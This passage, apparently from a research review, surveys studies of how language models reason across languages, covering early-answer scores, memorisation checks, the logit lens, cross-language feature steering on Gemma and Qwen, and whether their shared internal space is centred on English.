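| 14 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 32 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Larger models scored higher in every language, and the gap between English and Swahili scores fell from 0.30 to 0.23. But the largest model still scored lower in Swahili than the smallest did in English. On the harder AIME contest problems, no score in any language exceeded 0.06, so the models rarely had the answer before writing it down.

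Some of the early answers were probably memorised from the test. The team changed one number in problems that the largest model had solved without any chain of thought. The model still gave the old answer to 32% of the changed problems in English and 37% in Swahili. These figures are upper limits on memorisation, because about a tenth of the changes did not affect the correct answer.

The score also depends on how early a model writes its answer. Nemotron-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, scored only 0.11 in English and 0.18 in Swahili, although it solved far more problems from partial chains of thought in English than in Swahili. It often writes the answer early and then keeps checking it, so there is little text before the answer appears in which the model could already give it correctly.

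The team also used the logit lens to track the right answer's rank across the layers. Its rank rose in a similar way in every language, which suggests a common procedure. However, the answers are numbers, which look the same in every language, so this test can't show whether the procedure is centred on English. A direct comparison showed that hidden states for German, Chinese and Russian were closer to the English ones than hidden states for Japanese, Telugu or Swahili were.

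### Steering a model with features from another language

If a model has the right components but uses them too weakly in Korean, strengthening them should improve its Korean answers. Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*.

They took problems that a model solved in English but failed in Korean, and found features that were prominent in the successful solutions and absent from the failed ones. They dropped the most common of these, which often reflect general habits of writing. Then, while the model worked on Korean problems, they increased each remaining feature in proportion to how much stronger it was in English. They did the same for Thai, Vietnamese and Swahili, and repeated the experiment with Spanish in place of English.

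They measured the result as the share of the gap that steering recovers:

(steered accuracy − original accuracy) / (English accuracy − original accuracy).

On two mathematics tests, steering closed an average of 25% to 33% of Gemma's gap to English or Spanish, with average gains of 1.3 to 3.2 points. The share closed ranged from 1% to 69% across individual languages and tests. Qwen's Swahili score on MGSM rose from 15.2% to 19.6%, closing 6% of its gap to English. On psychology exam questions, steering closed 2% to 14% of Gemma's gap to English.

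The next table shows the team's checks on one of the mathematics tests, a set of 311 problems on which Gemma scored 56.9% in English. The last two rows give English scores after the team suppressed either the features chosen for each language pair or the same number of random features.

| Change to Gemma 2 9B | Thai | Korean | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 49.2% | 48.2% |
| Strengthen the chosen features | 49.2% | 52.4% | 51.8% |
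| Strengthen random features | 47.8% | 46.8% | 52.3% |
| Weaken the chosen features | 46.6% | 47.3% | 47.0% |
| Suppress the chosen features in English | 54.0% | 50.2% | 52.1% |
| Suppress random features in English | 55.2% | 55.1% | 55.5% |

Suppressing the chosen features lowered English accuracy by 4.8 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random features, so the model seems to use them. The evidence that they help other languages is weaker. In Vietnamese, random features worked slightly better than the chosen ones, and the one-point gain in Thai amounts to about three problems. The team also chose the features based on which problems the model got right and wrong in the same tests, so the gains might be smaller on new problems.

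Lim and colleagues tried a version of the simpler activation steering that Torres-Camps and colleagues used on the Kangaroo problems, shifting a model's hidden states towards those for English. This raised accuracy in the small models, and shifting the states away from English lowered it. Steering had much less effect in larger models. With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, steering towards English could make the answers more consistent with the English ones while lowering accuracy on two of the three tests. The team suggests that larger models have less room to improve, or that their hidden states are too complex for such a simple change.

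The middle-layer swaps by Lasbordes and colleagues are also an intervention. Such experiments show that a model's shared components affect its answers, but they don't test whether larger models have smaller accuracy gaps between languages because they share more. Testing that would require changing the amount of sharing while keeping the model's size fixed. The experiments also cover only models of at most 32 billion parameters, apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size Anthropic hasn't published.

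### A neutral space or an English one?

If the shared space is neutral between languages, a model should lose accuracy on languages far from English only when it converts text into or out of that space. Once it has converted a Telugu question, it should reason about it as well as about an English one. If the space is centred on English, languages with similar grammar and vocabulary should fit it better, and the model should also lose accuracy on distant languages while reasoning. In that case, a larger model's bigger shared space would not be enough to help those languages.

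On arithmetic problems, Enevoldsen and colleagues found that grammatical distance from English lowers accuracy about as much in larger models as in smaller ones. This fits an English-centred internal space. It would also fit a language-neutral space if larger models were no better than smaller ones at converting distant languages into it, or if the drop in accuracy came from tokenizers.

Evidence from inside the models suggests that the amount of training text in a language matters at least as much as its distance from English. Chinese differs greatly from English in grammar and script, but its hidden states were among the closest to English in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Yoruba stayed apart from the other languages in Gemma even though it uses the Latin alphabet. A language may therefore need enough training text before a model connects it to the shared space, however similar it is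 to English.

Other results favour a largely language-neutral space. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models on different mixtures of languages and found highly similar features across languages, with separate steps for producing words in each one. Song and colleagues examined 28 of the features they used for steering Korean, and 25 were active in both English and Korean, though typically more weakly in Korean. One that responds to words for "need" peaked at 63.6 in English and 28.0 in Korean. Steering also worked with features selected from Spanish solutions.

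Lindsey and colleagues describe a combination of the two, in which features are multilingual but English is the default output language. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the shared features for "large" connect more directly to the English word than to the French or Chinese words, which depend more on language-specific features. This could explain why the logit lens finds so much English, since it measures connections to words.

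A model's tendency to default to English at the output would reduce accuracy only a little when it writes just a short answer in Swahili, but could reduce it more in a long chain of thought, where the model has to override the default at every token. This would fit the large accuracy losses that Barua and colleagues measured on contest problems when models reasoned in the language of the question, and the much smaller losses after Lasbordes and colleagues trained a model extensively to reason in Swahili. The tracing experiments don't test this explanation because they used short prompts in high-resource languages.
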